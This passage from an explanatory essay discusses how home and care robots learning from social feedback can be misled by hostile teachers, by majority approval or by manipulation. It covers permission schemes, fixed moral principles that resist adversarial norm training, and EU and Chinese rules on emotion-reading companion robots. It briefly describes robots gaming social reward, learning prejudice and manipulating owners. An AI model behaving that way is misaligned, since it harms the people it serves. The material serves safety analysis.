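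A second problem is that the method assumes one reward is correct for everybody. If four residents of a care home like lively greetings and one prefers quiet, the program may treat her as hostile and reverse her choices. Each time she asks for quiet, it would become more confident that greetings should be lively. Reversing feedback makes sense when someone is trying to sabotage the robot, but it is a bad way to handle a minority preference. A robot should at least ask people for their reasons before reversing their feedback.

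A hostile teacher can hinder learning without lying. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) simulated a teacher who gave only true examples but always chose the least helpful ones. A learner that accounted for this strategy still learned effectively, while one that ignored it barely improved. A robot in a home would have to work out the teacher's strategy from much less evidence.

### Who may teach in a shared home

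Designers can also avoid some bad feedback by deciding in advance who may change which settings. Factories and laboratories use strict access controls, but *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) argues that these may be impractical for assistant robots at home, which several people need to use easily. If one person changes a healthcare robot's settings, another may not notice, or may notice but still follow the robot's suggestions. The paper also warns that someone could manipulate a robot to control or harm a member of the household, and describes research on access control for home robots as quite limited.

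Ignoring everyone but the owner would be too restrictive. *ELLA* (2026), which concerns a home robot that supports young children's language development, recommends planning for parents, siblings and visitors to join in, because a child can learn by explaining a story to a newcomer. But the robot can talk to a visitor without letting her change its policy. A household might divide permissions as follows.

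| What changes | Who can change it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and pace of speech | Anyone present | Until they leave |
| Distance from a particular person | That person | Until they change it |
| Rooms the robot may enter | An adult owner, through an explicit setting | Until an owner changes it |
| Maximum grip force | Nobody in the home | Permanent |

It would help with jokes if the program counted only one approval per person per evening. A visitor who laughed at the same joke five times could not then make the robot rate the joke as almost certainly good, and the owner could easily correct the robot the next day.

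These permissions require the robot to recognise people, which means storing information about their faces or voices, including those of visitors who never agreed to it. They also give power to whoever sets them up. If that person is abusing the robot, the permissions protect the abuser's settings. This is another reason to put some limits beyond the control of anyone in the home.

Permissions do not settle conflicts between people who are equally entitled to the robot's help. *LUDIUS* includes a case in which one person has asked the robot for scissors and another picks up the only pair first. The robot is supposed to point out the earlier request instead of snatching the scissors or forgetting who wanted them. A reward from only one of these people would favour that person.

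### Social approval as a source of norms

The defences so far assume that somebody knows which behaviour is right. Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil propose that robots should acquire norms through social feedback itself. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk on the proposal, *From social interaction to ethical AI*, argues that designers can check an ordinary product before they sell it, but cannot vet a machine in the same way if it will later change through contact with people. Such a machine needs to learn what the people around it consider acceptable, so it must respond to their approval and disapproval.

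The proposal does not require philosophers to agree on moral dilemmas first. It also suits much of everyday manners, where a norm may exist only because people follow it. If a family takes its shoes off at the door, a robot has nothing to learn beyond the custom itself, and a raised eyebrow is good evidence that the robot has broken a rule.

Approval comes only from the people who are there to give it. Suppose a robot in a staff room makes a joke about a cleaner's accent. Four people laugh, the cleaner is at home, and the program records a reward of 4. Asking more people in the room would give a more accurate estimate of the group's opinion, but the joke would be just as cruel. The same thing can happen when the cleaner is present but too polite or frightened to object. The robot has correctly learned a prejudice without manipulating anyone, so this differs from social reward hacking.

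In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) object to learning norms purely from others because the results follow common opinion, whether or not it is moral. They divide norms into conventions, which a system may learn from people, and moral norms, which it must derive from fixed principles. Four of their program's five principles prohibited harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and denying them access to resources, and the fifth required helping them.

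The program applies a principle by reasoning from general knowledge. If someone teaches it that kicking dogs is good, it looks up what kicking a dog involves, finds that this is a kind of harm and rejects the lesson. If none of the principles applies, it accepts what people have taught it.

Olson and Forbus tested the program on actions from studies of moral development, but reversed all the lessons, so that people were supposed to hit each other and eat with their fingers. Without the principles, the program accepted the reversed lesson in all 34 moral cases. With them, it judged 28 of those cases correctly and still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it mistakenly classified as harm.

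The results were correct in all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition, but in only one of the seven that depended on the duty to help. It is easier to deduce that kicking is harmful than to work out when someone needs help and how much. A robot with these principles might therefore refuse to hurt a visitor but learn to ignore one who had fallen over.

The test was also quite favourable to the program. Olson and Forbus described the actions in formal logic, added missing concepts by hand, and chose the label that fitted their principles when earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional. A robot would have to recognise from sound and images that a joke was demeaning, which is much harder than looking up the concept "kicking". Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) have since worked on planning actions when norms change, in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically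 Changing Norms*.

Someone also has to choose the fixed principles. Olson argued in 2022 that they should be norms humans collectively agree on, and that a system built on such norms could criticise what it had learned. People agree that robots should not injure anyone, but they disagree about what counts as unfair, and a company that builds in its own answer imposes it on every customer. The strongest candidates for fixed rules are therefore narrow prohibitions that protect people who cannot give feedback, while robots can still learn manners from social approval.

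### What the law restricts

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices.

The Act covers robots because it defines AI systems as machine-based systems whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A tutor like Tega, which estimated children's moods from their faces to calculate its reward, would probably be illegal in a European classroom. The SPARC robot would be less likely to break the ban because its policy relied on events in the game. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the program uses the smile to infer an emotion, so it is debatable whether the ban covers a robot that simply treats smiles as reward.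 The ban does not apply in private homes. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the workplace part as protecting workers rather than customers, so a robot waiter could still learn from diners' faces.

The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A whimper that delays an owner by a few minutes each morning would be unlikely to count as causing significant harm, but one that led her to give up her friends might. If the whimper follows only rules hand-written by a programmer, the toy may not count as an AI system, even though its effect on her is the same.

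China's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services deal more directly with companionship. The provisions described here come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, and the final rules may differ. The draft covered products and services that simulate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally. It did not exempt physical devices, so it would cover a talking companion like Poketomo if Sharp offered it to the public in China. A furry robot that only squeaks is a less certain case because it imitates an animal.

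The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or cause addiction. It required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them end a session easily, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children. Providers also had to assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene in extreme cases. A robot would therefore need to monitor its owner's emotions to protect her, whereas the European ban protects pupils and workers from such monitoring.

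The draft also required separate consent before a provider used people's interaction data to train its models. A manufacturer would need the owners' consent, for example, before pooling data from 10,000 robots to find which way of saying goodbye earned the most strokes.
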